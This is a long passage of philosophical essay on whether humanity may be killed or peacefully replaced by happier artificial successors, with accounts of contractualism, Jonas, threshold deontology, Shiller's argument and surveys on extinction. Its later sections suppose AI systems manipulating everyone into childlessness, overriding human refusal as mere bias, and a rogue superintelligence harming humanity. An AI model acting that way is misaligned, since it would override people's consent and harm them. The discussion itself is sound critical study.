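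People who are never born have no objection because we never have to justify anything to them. Finneron-Burns adds that if possible people could object to not being created, we would be acting wrongly whenever we were not creating someone. A moral theory with this implication isn't much use, because even great effort would not let us avoid wrongdoing. Every combination of sperm and egg is a different possible person, and a woman can carry only one pregnancy every nine months or so.

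Eight billion people can object to a principle that permits anyone to kill everybody if happier successors will follow, because they would lose their lives. Only the successors could object to a principle forbidding the killing, and if everyone obeys it, they will never exist to do so. Finneron-Burns treats causing extinction and allowing it as interchangeable for her purposes, so the astronomer is no more justified than the ruler. People could reasonably reject a principle that let the astronomer do nothing when she could press the button without sacrificing anything.

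Even a strong objection to a principle can be outweighed. An attacker has a reason to object to a principle that permits killing in self-defence, but his victim's reasons are stronger. Finneron-Burns also discusses Crake, a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to kill humanity for the sake of the environment and has designed a gentler species to live after us. A colleague of hers suggested that Crake might have a personal reason to pursue his cause if he needed it to live a fulfilling life. She replies that his victims' reasons not to be killed would surely be stronger. The same reply would apply to a scientist who had devoted her life to building successors.

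Beard and Kaczmarek think that Scanlon's theory itself doesn't prevent possible people from having a claim to exist. If they are right, contractualism may protect us much less than it seems. In the example, each victim ends up 41 units worse off, but a successor who never lived would miss a whole life worth 80.8 units. Since contractualists compare individuals, the successor might have the stronger objection. The humans who would be born if humanity continued would have claims too, but each would miss only 80 units. To still prohibit the killing, a contractualist who let possible people object would have to say that being killed is much worse than never coming to exist, even when the life that never begins would have been longer and happier.

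Successors who already exist can object on their own behalf. If they will die without energy that people also need to live, each of them may have as strong an objection as any of us, and it is unclear which principle everyone could accept.

### Jonas and the duty that humanity continue

Jonas disagreed with contractualists, who see nothing wrong in the end of civilisation apart from its effects on people. His imperative requires us to make sure that the effects of our actions are "not destructive of the future possibility of" genuine human life. He thought that people may gamble with their own lives, but that no improvement in their own circumstances would entitle them to gamble with humanity's existence.

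Whether a successor could satisfy this duty depends on what has to continue. Jonas valued human beings for their freedom and moral responsibility, which a machine might also have. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is a set of capabilities rather than a species, it could continue without any humans. Since the duty is to make sure something continues, a ruler who killed everyone and left morally responsible machines behind might not violate it.

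Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives each of its trees but survives only if new ones grow. A forester with orders to keep a forest going could fell every tree at once, so long as he replanted. He could replace oaks with pines only if his orders didn't require an oak forest. If Jonas's duty is to preserve human beings, no machine could satisfy it. But if the duty is only to keep moral responsibility in the world, something else has to explain why the ruler may not kill us.

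Even on the wider reading, a successor might need some connection with human history. Frick imagines successive human generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of the one before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A machine civilisation that had never heard of us might fall short of genuine human life for the same reason, even if it behaved responsibly.

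Jonas's refusal to gamble may be more useful against a real ruler than his account of what has to continue. The ruler would need to know that his machines could act for moral reasons before he killed the only beings known to act for such reasons, and it is hard to see how he could be sure.

Jonas's imperative could also conflict with the prohibition on killing. Suppose that humanity will die out unless someone kills a million innocent people. Kant called a conflict of duties "inconceivable", and perhaps a person who refuses to kill doesn't violate Jonas's imperative, since its wording concerns the effects of our actions. But this is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks it vitally important that humanity continue.

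### When the stakes are high enough

Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice though the world perish. An absolutist who agrees with him will not kill one innocent person even to save everybody else. Many people regard this as a reason to reject deontology. Some deontologists, including the legal philosopher Michael Moore, take a less extreme view, on which killing is prohibited unless the consequences of not killing would be bad enough. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls such a rule a threshold constraint.

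On the simple version, the threshold is a fixed number of lives. On a sliding scale, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Let *K* be the number of innocent people someone would kill, *D* the number of other people whose deaths this would prevent, and *t* the number who must be saved for each person killed. One way to write the sliding version is that the killing may be permissible only if

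D ≥ t × K

Suppose that *t* is 1,000, and that an epidemic will kill all eight billion people unless somebody bombs the city where it began. If the bomb kills a million people, it saves 7,999 people for each one it kills, which is well above the threshold.

Killing everyone to create better beings saves nobody, so *D* is zero. The same person cannot be both killed and saved, so *D* cannot exceed eight billion minus *K*. When *t* is 1,000, the threshold could therefore never permit killing more than about eight million people. If only the deaths of existing people count, killing everyone fails to meet any threshold, however low.

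The people in the bombed city may also have less to lose. If the epidemic would have killed them within a week, the bomb takes only a few days from each. Some deontologists distinguish hastening a death that is about to happen anyway from causing one. They would, for example, let a climber cut the rope to a falling companion who is dragging him down. The ruler's victims are not about to die, and each loses forty years.

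A ruler could also claim that killing us would spare future people a great deal of suffering. In the example, about 125 future humans would be born for each person alive now, so he would not reach a threshold of 1,000 per person killed even if all of them would lead terrible lives. He would reach the threshold if humanity had about 80,000 years left instead of 10,000. But he would also have to show that killing was the only way to prevent those lives, and people could prevent them by not having children.

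Larry Alexander, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry with Moore, is the best-known critic of the threshold. It is hard to explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. A threshold would also mean that we could make a killing permissible by putting more people in danger, which is absurd. If it were 1,000 lives, we would not be permitted to kill one innocent person to save 999 others, but we could push another person into danger and then be permitted to kill the innocent one to save all 1,000.

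A defender of the threshold can reply that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. This explains why we can't say how many lives must be at stake to lift the prohibition on killing, though it doesn't explain why any number should lift it. It may be better to think of the threshold as the point at which our duty to save people, which grows stronger as more of them are in danger, outweighs our duty not to kill. On this account, the threshold depends on what we owe to others, and it is doubtful that we owe it to anyone to create successors.

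### Lives at risk and lives that have not begun

*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2020) describes the threshold as a certain number of lives at risk. Possible successors are not at risk, because nobody dies if they are never created.

Knutsson notes that killing to prevent something worse is less objectionable than killing to create more good. He considers that a utilitarian might reply that killing everyone is the lesser evil, because failing to create so much happiness would be a greater one. Knutsson points out that this changes the meaning of "lesser evil" from the option with less that is bad in it to the option with the greatest balance of good over bad. A deontologist has no reason to accept the second meaning, since the catastrophes that led people to abandon absolutism were catastrophes in the ordinary sense.

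A different case is a harder test of the view that only prevented harms count. Suppose a virus will make everyone infertile tomorrow but do them no other harm, and the only way to stop it is to bomb a city of a million people. The bombing would prevent no deaths. It would prevent a great deal of disappointment, and perhaps much of the despair that Scheffler expects, but many deontologists would still refuse to kill a million people for that. A further-loss theorist may find it very hard to refuse, since 996 billion future lives depend on the bombing.

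Somebody who would bomb the city for the sake of those future lives already counts lives that have not begun towards the threshold. To exclude the successors, she would have to explain why only human lives count, perhaps by appealing to humanity's value in itself. If future lives count simply because they would be good, the same reason applies to the successors' lives.

Counting only the deaths and suffering of existing beings protects us from successors who do not exist yet, but it may not protect us from those who do. Suppose eight trillion conscious machines will die unless they take energy that people need to live. A thousand machines would survive for each person who died, just enough to reach the threshold. A deontologist could set the threshold higher, or hold that machines have a lower moral status than people, but neither reply would be convincing if she adopted it only to save us.

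### Killing to prevent more killing

Critics also say that constraints are paradoxical, an objection known as the paradox of deontology. Suppose a gunman is about to murder five people, and we can stop him only by killing an innocent bystander. A deontologist thinks that killing innocent people is terribly wrong, but she forbids the one killing that would prevent five others. Rawling contrasts this with the consequentialist view that such killings are bad, so there should be as few of them as possible.

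One answer is that each of us has a personal duty not to kill, rather than a duty to keep the number of killings down. Critics find this self-absorbed because it seems to put one's own innocence above the lives of four strangers. Another answer relies on the separateness of persons. Nobody suffers five murders, so perhaps five murders aren't a greater wrong than one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning would also make five deaths no worse than one, leaving us no reason to turn the trolley away from the five workers. It considers how numbers matter a serious unsolved problem for deontologists.

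The paradox has much less force against someone who refuses to kill and replace humanity. It relies on deontologists' own concern that innocent people should not be killed, and shows that killing would serve this concern better. The ruler prevents no killings and adds eight billion. A utilitarian can still argue that the result would be better, but that is the usual disagreement about whether good results can justify killing, and it doesn't reveal any tension within the deontologist's view.

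The paradox could return if so many future humans would be murdered that killing everyone now would reduce the total number of murders. A deontologist would then need one of the answers above, or a threshold. A threshold of 1,000 lives for each person killed would not be met even if every future human were going to be murdered, because there would be only about 125 future humans for each of the ruler's victims.

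### What it costs to count created lives

Suppose a deontologist counts the successors' happy lives after all, but keeps a high threshold. She allows the killing of an innocent person only if it adds at least a thousand lives' worth of welfare (80,000 units in the example).

Replacing humanity with successors who are 1 per cent happier falls far short of that. For each victim, the lives created afterwards would contain only 140 more units of welfare than if humanity continued. The extra welfare would be just about enough if the successors were nine times as happy as we are, or if they were only 1 per cent happier but the future lasted about eight million years. Those who expect humanity's descendants to settle other galaxies would regard both figures as small.

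She has then conceded that it is permissible to kill eight billion people who threaten no one and are in no danger, because the beings who replace them will be happy enough. She still disagrees with the total utilitarian, but only about how much happiness would justify the killing. She can no longer say that the killing is wrong because of what it does to the victims, since the same killing would be permissible if the successors were happier.

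Counting created lives also strengthens Alexander's objection about the 999 people. Someone who falls short of a threshold for lives created only has to plan for more successors, whereas with a threshold for lives saved he would have to find more people in danger or wrong people by endangering them himself.

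## Replacement without killing

Humanity could also give way to a successor without anyone dying early. Suppose people gradually stop having children, live out their lives among machines they have built, and leave the Earth to the machines. A prohibition on killing gives us no reason to object, because nobody kills anyone, and nobody loses years of life that a successor would have to make up for. Some philosophers think we would have good reason to choose such an ending. Others would see it as a terrible loss even if everybody wanted it.

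### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

He makes two assumptions about technology. The first is that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way we like, so that they could fall in love or write novels about self-doubt. He admits he can't properly defend the claim that such minds could be conscious, but sketches an argument for it. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do the work of neurons, then a machine with the right structure would act as we do. When animals behave as we do because of similar processes in their heads, we think they have similar experiences. He expects we would have to think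 the same about the machine.

He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave our own faults out of the minds we design. Evolution favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we grow old, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Someone designing a mind from scratch need not copy any of this, but the designers will be human, with these same faults, and may find it harder than he expects.

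The moral part of the argument relies on what Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which is that we should give future generations much better lives when this would require a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they will be. He defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when this would harm future generations far more. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own gain, even though many of those who later suffer from it would never have existed if we had stopped.

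Shiller thinks the principle against making lives worse no longer differs from the principle of making them better when our choices determine who will exist. Heating the planet brings about one population instead of a happier one, without making any particular member of it worse off. The duty not to harm the future must then be a duty not to choose the less happy population, which is hard to tell apart from a duty to choose the happier one. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, and if only the harm counted, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

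In a footnote, he considers whether the future has a default course that we must not make worse but need not improve. He doubts that we can identify one when so much depends on our choices. But people will presumably keep having children unless somebody persuades them to stop, which seems a clear enough default. Someone could accept a duty to leave later generations lives as good as ours without accepting a duty to replace them with something happier.

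Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select the child with the best expected life from those they could have. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours the artificial child. He considers the case for replacing humanity even stronger, because every later generation would benefit as well.

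He sets conditions that distinguish his proposal from a harmful transition. He rules out forcing the change on people who don't want it, and his proposal doesn't call for suicide. One generation could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He would not bar anyone from having natural children. He doesn't claim that carrying on as we are would be wrong, only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

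The condition that the cost be comparatively low protects people less than it seems to, because even a large cost can be low beside an enormous benefit. In the invented example of the eight billion, suppose people die out naturally over forty years and successors who are 10 per cent happier then take over. This adds 7,968 billion units of welfare compared with humanity continuing. If childlessness halved the welfare of everyone now alive, the loss would be 160 billion units, only 2 per cent of the gain. Shiller has nothing so grim in mind, since he says the change would have to be possible in relative comfort. But his principle applies only when the cost is comparatively low, and it does not forbid force when the benefit is large. To rule out force, he needs something like the right to reproductive autonomy, which he mentions but does not develop.

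His conditions also seem to cover only people. In another footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial creatures, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Animals cannot agree to this, and he does not say how it would happen.

### Three objections he considers

Shiller argues that artificial creatures could have imperfections too, in whatever amount was best for them. This is a reply to the objection that our imperfections make our lives better, because an achievement means more if we could have failed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings had exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to mismanage money so that becoming solvent will mean more to them. If some difficulties do improve a life, we could build them in, though the creatures might feel differently about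 their struggles if they learned that a designer had planned them.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects starting again to be easier, since our bodies were not built for easy repair. Even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space, and he thinks the same resources would go much further with efficient machines. This is a guess about engineering, and if medicine turned out to be the easier route, his principle would favour improved humans, unless the machines' lower resource needs outweighed that advantage.

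The last objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity, as pandas and whales do. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than people are, and that we could return much of the Earth to nature if they needed less of it. He also doubts that it would be fair to create beings with worse lives just for variety. If the species itself is valuable, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

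This last suggestion is a large concession, because humanity isn't extinct if the communities survive. Somebody also has to decide how large the communities should be, and the people in them might object to being there mainly for variety.

Shiller thinks the remaining resistance comes from attachment to our own kind, and he compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But a racist employer denies a job to someone who exists, whereas a couple who prefer a human baby deny nothing to the artificial child they might have had, because that child never exists. Shiller could answer that if we heat the planet, we also deny nothing to the happier people who will never live as a result. That answer works only against those who think we owe something to possible people, or at least that we must choose the happier population.

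He accepts that some readers will treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might deny that we could ever make artificial minds or know that we had made them, claim that our value is irreplaceable, or claim that we owe future generations very little. He finds the first reply reasonable but risky to rely on for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, because a better understanding of minds could show that it is wrong.

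### The same method for other reasons

Pro-extinctionists who want no successor recommend much the same method. Benatar calls the result a dying-extinction, as opposed to a killing-extinction. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out".

Shiller's dwindling population resembles Benatar's phased extinction. If each generation were a quarter the size of the one before, eight billion people would be followed by two billion, then 500 million, and after about seventeen generations nobody would be left. The final generation would be a handful of people instead of billions, but about 2.7 billion more people would be born than if all births stopped at once. For Benatar, that is a serious drawback, because each birth is a harm. Shiller can hope to avoid the trade-off, since he expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company as well as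 each other.

For a classical utilitarian such as Tännsjö, stepping down is obligatory, not merely decent, if it leads to a greater sum of happiness than any available alternative. In that case, people who insist on continuing the species act wrongly. A utilitarian might still want laws to protect their freedom to have children, but only because such laws usually have good results.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial successors could help give our own lives meaning. He starts from Scheffler's case of a person who will live a normal lifespan but knows that a catastrophe will destroy humanity thirty days after her death. Her life is no shorter, yet much of what she does now seems pointless. Danaher concludes that our lives get some of their meaning from what he calls a collective afterlife, the continued existence of human-like beings after we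 die. Scheffler had human beings in mind, but Danaher thinks artificial ones would do if they were enough like us. They might also be more likely to survive, since they could be less prone to disease and infirmity.

He claims only that we have a reason to create such artificial offspring, and that other obligations might outweigh this reason. It gives us no reason to stop having human descendants. If we want someone to carry on, having both kinds of descendants is safer than having only one.

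On Danaher's argument, the successors must also see the world roughly as we do and care about similar things, or their survival will do little for the meaning of our lives. Shiller wants creatures with the best possible lives, but they might be so strange to us that the last humans would find no comfort in their company. His proposal would then harm people more than he expects.

### What advocates of succession ask for

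The idea now has supporters in the technology industry. An extract at the Center for Genetics and Society describes a symposium called "Worthy Successor", held in a $30 million mansion. It was based on the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's view that advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" it to humanity to determine the future of life. He told a reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about machines that remain our tools forever.

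TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes another of his definitions, in which a worthy successor has more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests he thinks moral value follows from the other qualities. For Shiller, the successor's well-being justifies the change, so a machine that was brilliant and hard to destroy but felt nothing would give us no reason to make way for it.

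Neither definition limits how the successor may take over. A machine could fit the second one and still kill everybody. The first is slightly more restrictive, since few of us would gladly prefer a killer, but one reader's preference isn't the consent of eight billion people. Faggella does not seem to welcome every route. Part of his conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published in NonZero Newsletter (2026), covered succession scenarios to avoid. He also asks guests on his podcast how we should define and create a successor. One episode, with Joe Carlsmith, who works on making AI safe, is called *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, and such a civilisation might still include people.

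Not everyone who attends these events wants to be replaced. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling a Worthy Successor symposium that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. On the other side, a reader of the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* thinks it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now. The reader still agrees that many forms are obviously bad and that irreversible changes need great care.

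Another post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests why people who build AI may find the idea attractive. If they believe their work is dangerous, they will be drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future is good. One such story is that whatever replaces us will be better than we are, though according to the post other justifications are more common, such as that it is better for the good guys to build the technology first. This may explain why some people believe in succession, but it can't show that they are mistaken. It also makes the builders' enthusiasm weak evidence that everybody else would agree.

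### Whether everyone would have chosen it

A peaceful replacement is fully voluntary only if everybody agrees to it, which is hard to imagine. If 99 per cent of people decided to have no children, the other 1 per cent would still number 80 million. If that group doubled every thirty years, there would be eight billion people again in about two centuries. So if people remain free to have children, the likely result is a smaller human population living alongside the successors, unless nearly everyone permanently stops wanting children.

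Anybody determined to replace everyone would have to use some kind of force, though not necessarily killing. Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, imagines that chimps once raised llamas for meat. The llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. No chimp died early, and the llamas may well have used the planet better, but they made a decision that belonged to the chimps. A virus that secretly made everyone infertile would also cause a dying-extinction in which people lived out their natural lives. We can't assume that people chose to be replaced just because nobody was killed.

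A baby born the day before humanity decides to stop having children will grow up in the last generation without having had any say. At thirty, she and others her age may want children. People like her could still reverse the decision for about forty years after it was made, but after that nobody could. If her elders had spent those years closing the schools and maternity wards, she would have a right to have children but little real chance to bring them up. Her elders' consent wouldn't be enough to make the extinction voluntary for her.

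Economic pressure could have a similar effect without anybody intending it. Suppose machines do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people. Wages fall, while the machines' owners, or eventually the machines themselves, outbid families for land and electricity. Every sale is legal. Because rent is so high, young couples put off having children until it is too late. Humanity could then die out through billions of private decisions, most of which people would have made differently if they could have afforded to.

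To know whether people have chosen to be replaced, we should ask what they would do if they had enough to raise a family. Couples already have fewer children than they want because of the price of housing, and we don't say that anyone forced them. Some people would call replacement voluntary for the same reason, since no one's rights were violated. Shiller wants to route land, energy and materials to artificial creatures because the creatures would use these resources more efficiently. This might be harmless if people had already freely given up having children, but if the resources went to the creatures first, people might have no children because they had lost the means to support them.

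Persuasion is harder to judge. Torres imagines an artificial superintelligence that is extraordinarily good at social manipulation and convinces everyone that Benatar is right that being born is a harm. People stop having children, and the species dies out. Torres thinks an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the machine used genuinely good philosophical arguments and coerced nobody.

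It is hard to tell good arguments from effective ones when a much more capable machine is presenting them. A doctor who explains the risks of an operation and a salesman who preys on a customer's loneliness may both get the signature they want. But we expect that if the operation were a bad idea, the doctor's patient would learn this and refuse. So it would help to know whether the machine could have convinced us of the opposite just as easily. If it could, our agreement would be evidence of how persuasive it was, but very little evidence about whether we should stop having children. This could be true even if the machine sincerely believed its own arguments.

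The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described a more troubling case, in which a benevolent superintelligence knows far more about us than we do. It concludes, out of compassion, that it would be better if beings like us did not exist, and it attributes our disagreement to an evolved bias in favour of existing. It doesn't want our matter or our land, so we can't object that it is acting selfishly.

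Suppose that the successor then asks for our consent. If it treats a yes as insight and a no as bias, the request is a formality. Shiller comes close to this when he compares our attachment to our species with racism, although he would not override anyone who remained attached. Bias may well explain some of our reluctance, and a person can be mistaken about whether her life is worth continuing. But a right to refuse gives us little protection if we first have to give the successor a good reason, especially when it can out-argue everyone alive.

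None of this makes it wrong for people to argue openly for extinction. In a paper on which paths to extinction are permissible, Knutsson (2022) defends ordinary activities such as publishing a book, advising a government or arguing that money for space settlement should go to preventing violence. He leaves out killing, collective suicide and forced sterilisation, and contrasts his proposals with a website's call for activists to infiltrate and sabotage asteroid-deflection programmes. His paper concerns extinction without replacement, but advocates of a successor could use the same defence. It is plausible because readers can argue back on roughly equal terms, which they could not do with Metzinger's machine.

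### An heir in case of disaster

Creating a successor is much easier to justify if humanity is already going to die out. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that we prepare artificial successors as a kind of insurance, to take over if something like runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic wiped us out. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and don't want to bring it about. Panickssery, who rejects replacement, also thinks it worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable. She objects to replacing our own descendants with a successor we think would be better.

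In the insurance case, the successors take nothing from anyone because the world would otherwise be empty. But it matters when they take over. A 5 per cent chance of extinction this century might be a good reason to prepare successors, just as a small chance of fire is a good reason to insure a house, but it is no reason to let them take over early. Successors that started work while people could still be saved might use energy or medicine that those people needed to survive.

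Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept the prospect of extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might do more good if we spent them on preventing it. He concedes that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. His stronger objection is that if AI itself caused the extinction, a rogue superintelligence could stop the successors from ever starting up, perhaps to take their computers. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. Erler answers that if we had friendly machines capable of stopping a rogue superintelligence, we could expect them to save humanity too, so the plan would work only when we no longer needed it.

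They also suggest that the rogue machine might be a fairly satisfactory successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the standard scenarios, someone builds a powerful tool for a particular purpose, and it pursues that purpose in a disastrous way. For example, a machine built to find a cure for cancer might give everyone cancer to speed up the search. There is little reason to expect such a machine to be conscious or to have the qualities we would want in an heir.

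Lavazza and Vilaça apparently allow for successors with no conscious experience at all, which leads Erler to consider whether we could survive human extinction as unconscious machines. According to some philosophers, a person survives as long as there is a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires. If they are right, and a machine could have all of these without feeling anything, perhaps we could survive in this way. We might even benefit from it, if knowledge or achievement is good for us whether or not we experience it.

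Erler is not persuaded. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we became superb pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If the successors are not us, it is doubtful that their existence would have much value, because they would have no conscious experience. So he recommends reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI, along with tests of whether we had succeeded.

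He calls an extinction benign if humanity disappears but its members live on in a new form. In that case nobody has lost their life. If the successors are other beings, they may still be well worth having when the only alternative is an empty world, and they could come about without anyone doing wrong.

### Whether a peaceful end would still be bad

Now suppose nobody forces or deceives anyone. People have ample means to raise families, but they prefer to leave the future to conscious machines, and the last humans die contented in old age.

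An equivalence theorist need not find anything bad in this, because nothing in the process is bad. Finneron-Burns similarly concludes that, under contractualism, a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. But a view can permit a peaceful ending without recommending it. On a person-affecting view, creating happy machines is not better for anybody than having human children would have been, so it gives us no reason to let the machines replace us. Shiller also needs to claim that we should choose the happier population.

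Further-loss theorists would disagree among themselves. Sidgwick condemned a universal refusal to have children because it would prevent future happiness. If successors supplied at least as much happiness, his objection would no longer apply, and someone who cared only about the total would welcome the change. But someone who thinks humanity is valuable in itself could still regard its end as a great loss. She might accept that everyone acted within their rights and still be sad, as we are when the last members of an old choir vote to disband.

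She could go further and say that people ought not to have chosen it. Jonas thought humanity has a duty to continue, and people cannot cancel such a duty just by all agreeing to ignore it. But if a peaceful replacement came about because everyone now alive wanted to be childless, the duty would require somebody to have children for the sake of the species, and it is not clear whom we could ask. Most people drawn to Jonas's view would not force anyone to have children, though they could still urge people to reconsider or ask for volunteers.

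### What surveys can tell us

In one version of their study, Schubert and colleagues described a catastrophe that left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children instead of killing them. The 208 British and 153 American participants in this version compared the two steps, and a larger share of them chose the step from near-extinction to extinction as the worse one than when the catastrophe killed people. The American difference could more easily be due to chance than the British one.

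The results don't show that people mind the end of humanity more when nobody dies, because participants only said which of two differences was greater. A participant might count one unit of badness for each per cent of people killed, and another 50 if humanity ends. The first difference would then be 80 units and the second 70, so she would pick the first. If she counted only a fifth of a unit for each per cent sterilised, the differences would be 16 and 54, and she would pick the second. Her answer changes because she finds sterilisation less bad than killing, though she minds the end of humanity equally in both cases.

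The experiment also provides little evidence about a replacement that people choose, because the sterility in the story was sudden and unwanted, and no successor followed it.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. About 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said it would. Between a fifth and a quarter thought it neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten in either country thought it good. The reasons people agreed with most strongly were that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that the victims would suffer. Most had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction worse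 than a painless one, but on average still considered a painless one bad.

This suggests that many people hold something like a further-loss view, at least when they stop to think about it. But it is hard to know what they would say about a successor without a study that describes one and asks them. A machine civilisation might continue human progress, and people who want to protect future generations might or might not count machines as part of those generations.

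Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited professors and students to take a survey that Torres helped run, with about fifty questions. The introduction included questions about what we should think if a new species of humans replaced us, or if our extinction were entirely voluntary. Torres explained in the comments that most questions concerned extinction with no successors, while others were about *Homo sapiens* turning into a posthuman species.

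The comments show that the wording of the questions mattered a lot. One question was whether a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader pointed out that this could mean either better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Another reader, who had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many of the questions, said that some of them called for predictions nobody is qualified to make, such as whether the world would contain more well-being without us. One philosopher had to tick "disagree" next to a sentence from their own work because the survey had quoted it without the surrounding argument.

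Even a perfectly worded survey could not settle whether a peaceful replacement would be bad. Most people once thought slavery acceptable, and a majority can be wrong about extinction too. Still, a philosopher who relies on intuitions about imaginary cases has some reason to check whether other people share them, and it helps a little that the American and Chinese answers were so similar.

Surveys matter much more to the question of consent. If someone proposes to replace humanity only with people's agreement, what people want partly determines whether the replacement would be permissible, even if their reasons are poor. In each country Coleman and colleagues surveyed, about seven in ten respondents said that extinction would be bad. Some of them might change their minds if they heard about a flourishing successor, but a plan that needs nearly everyone to agree could fail because of the one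 in a hundred who did not.
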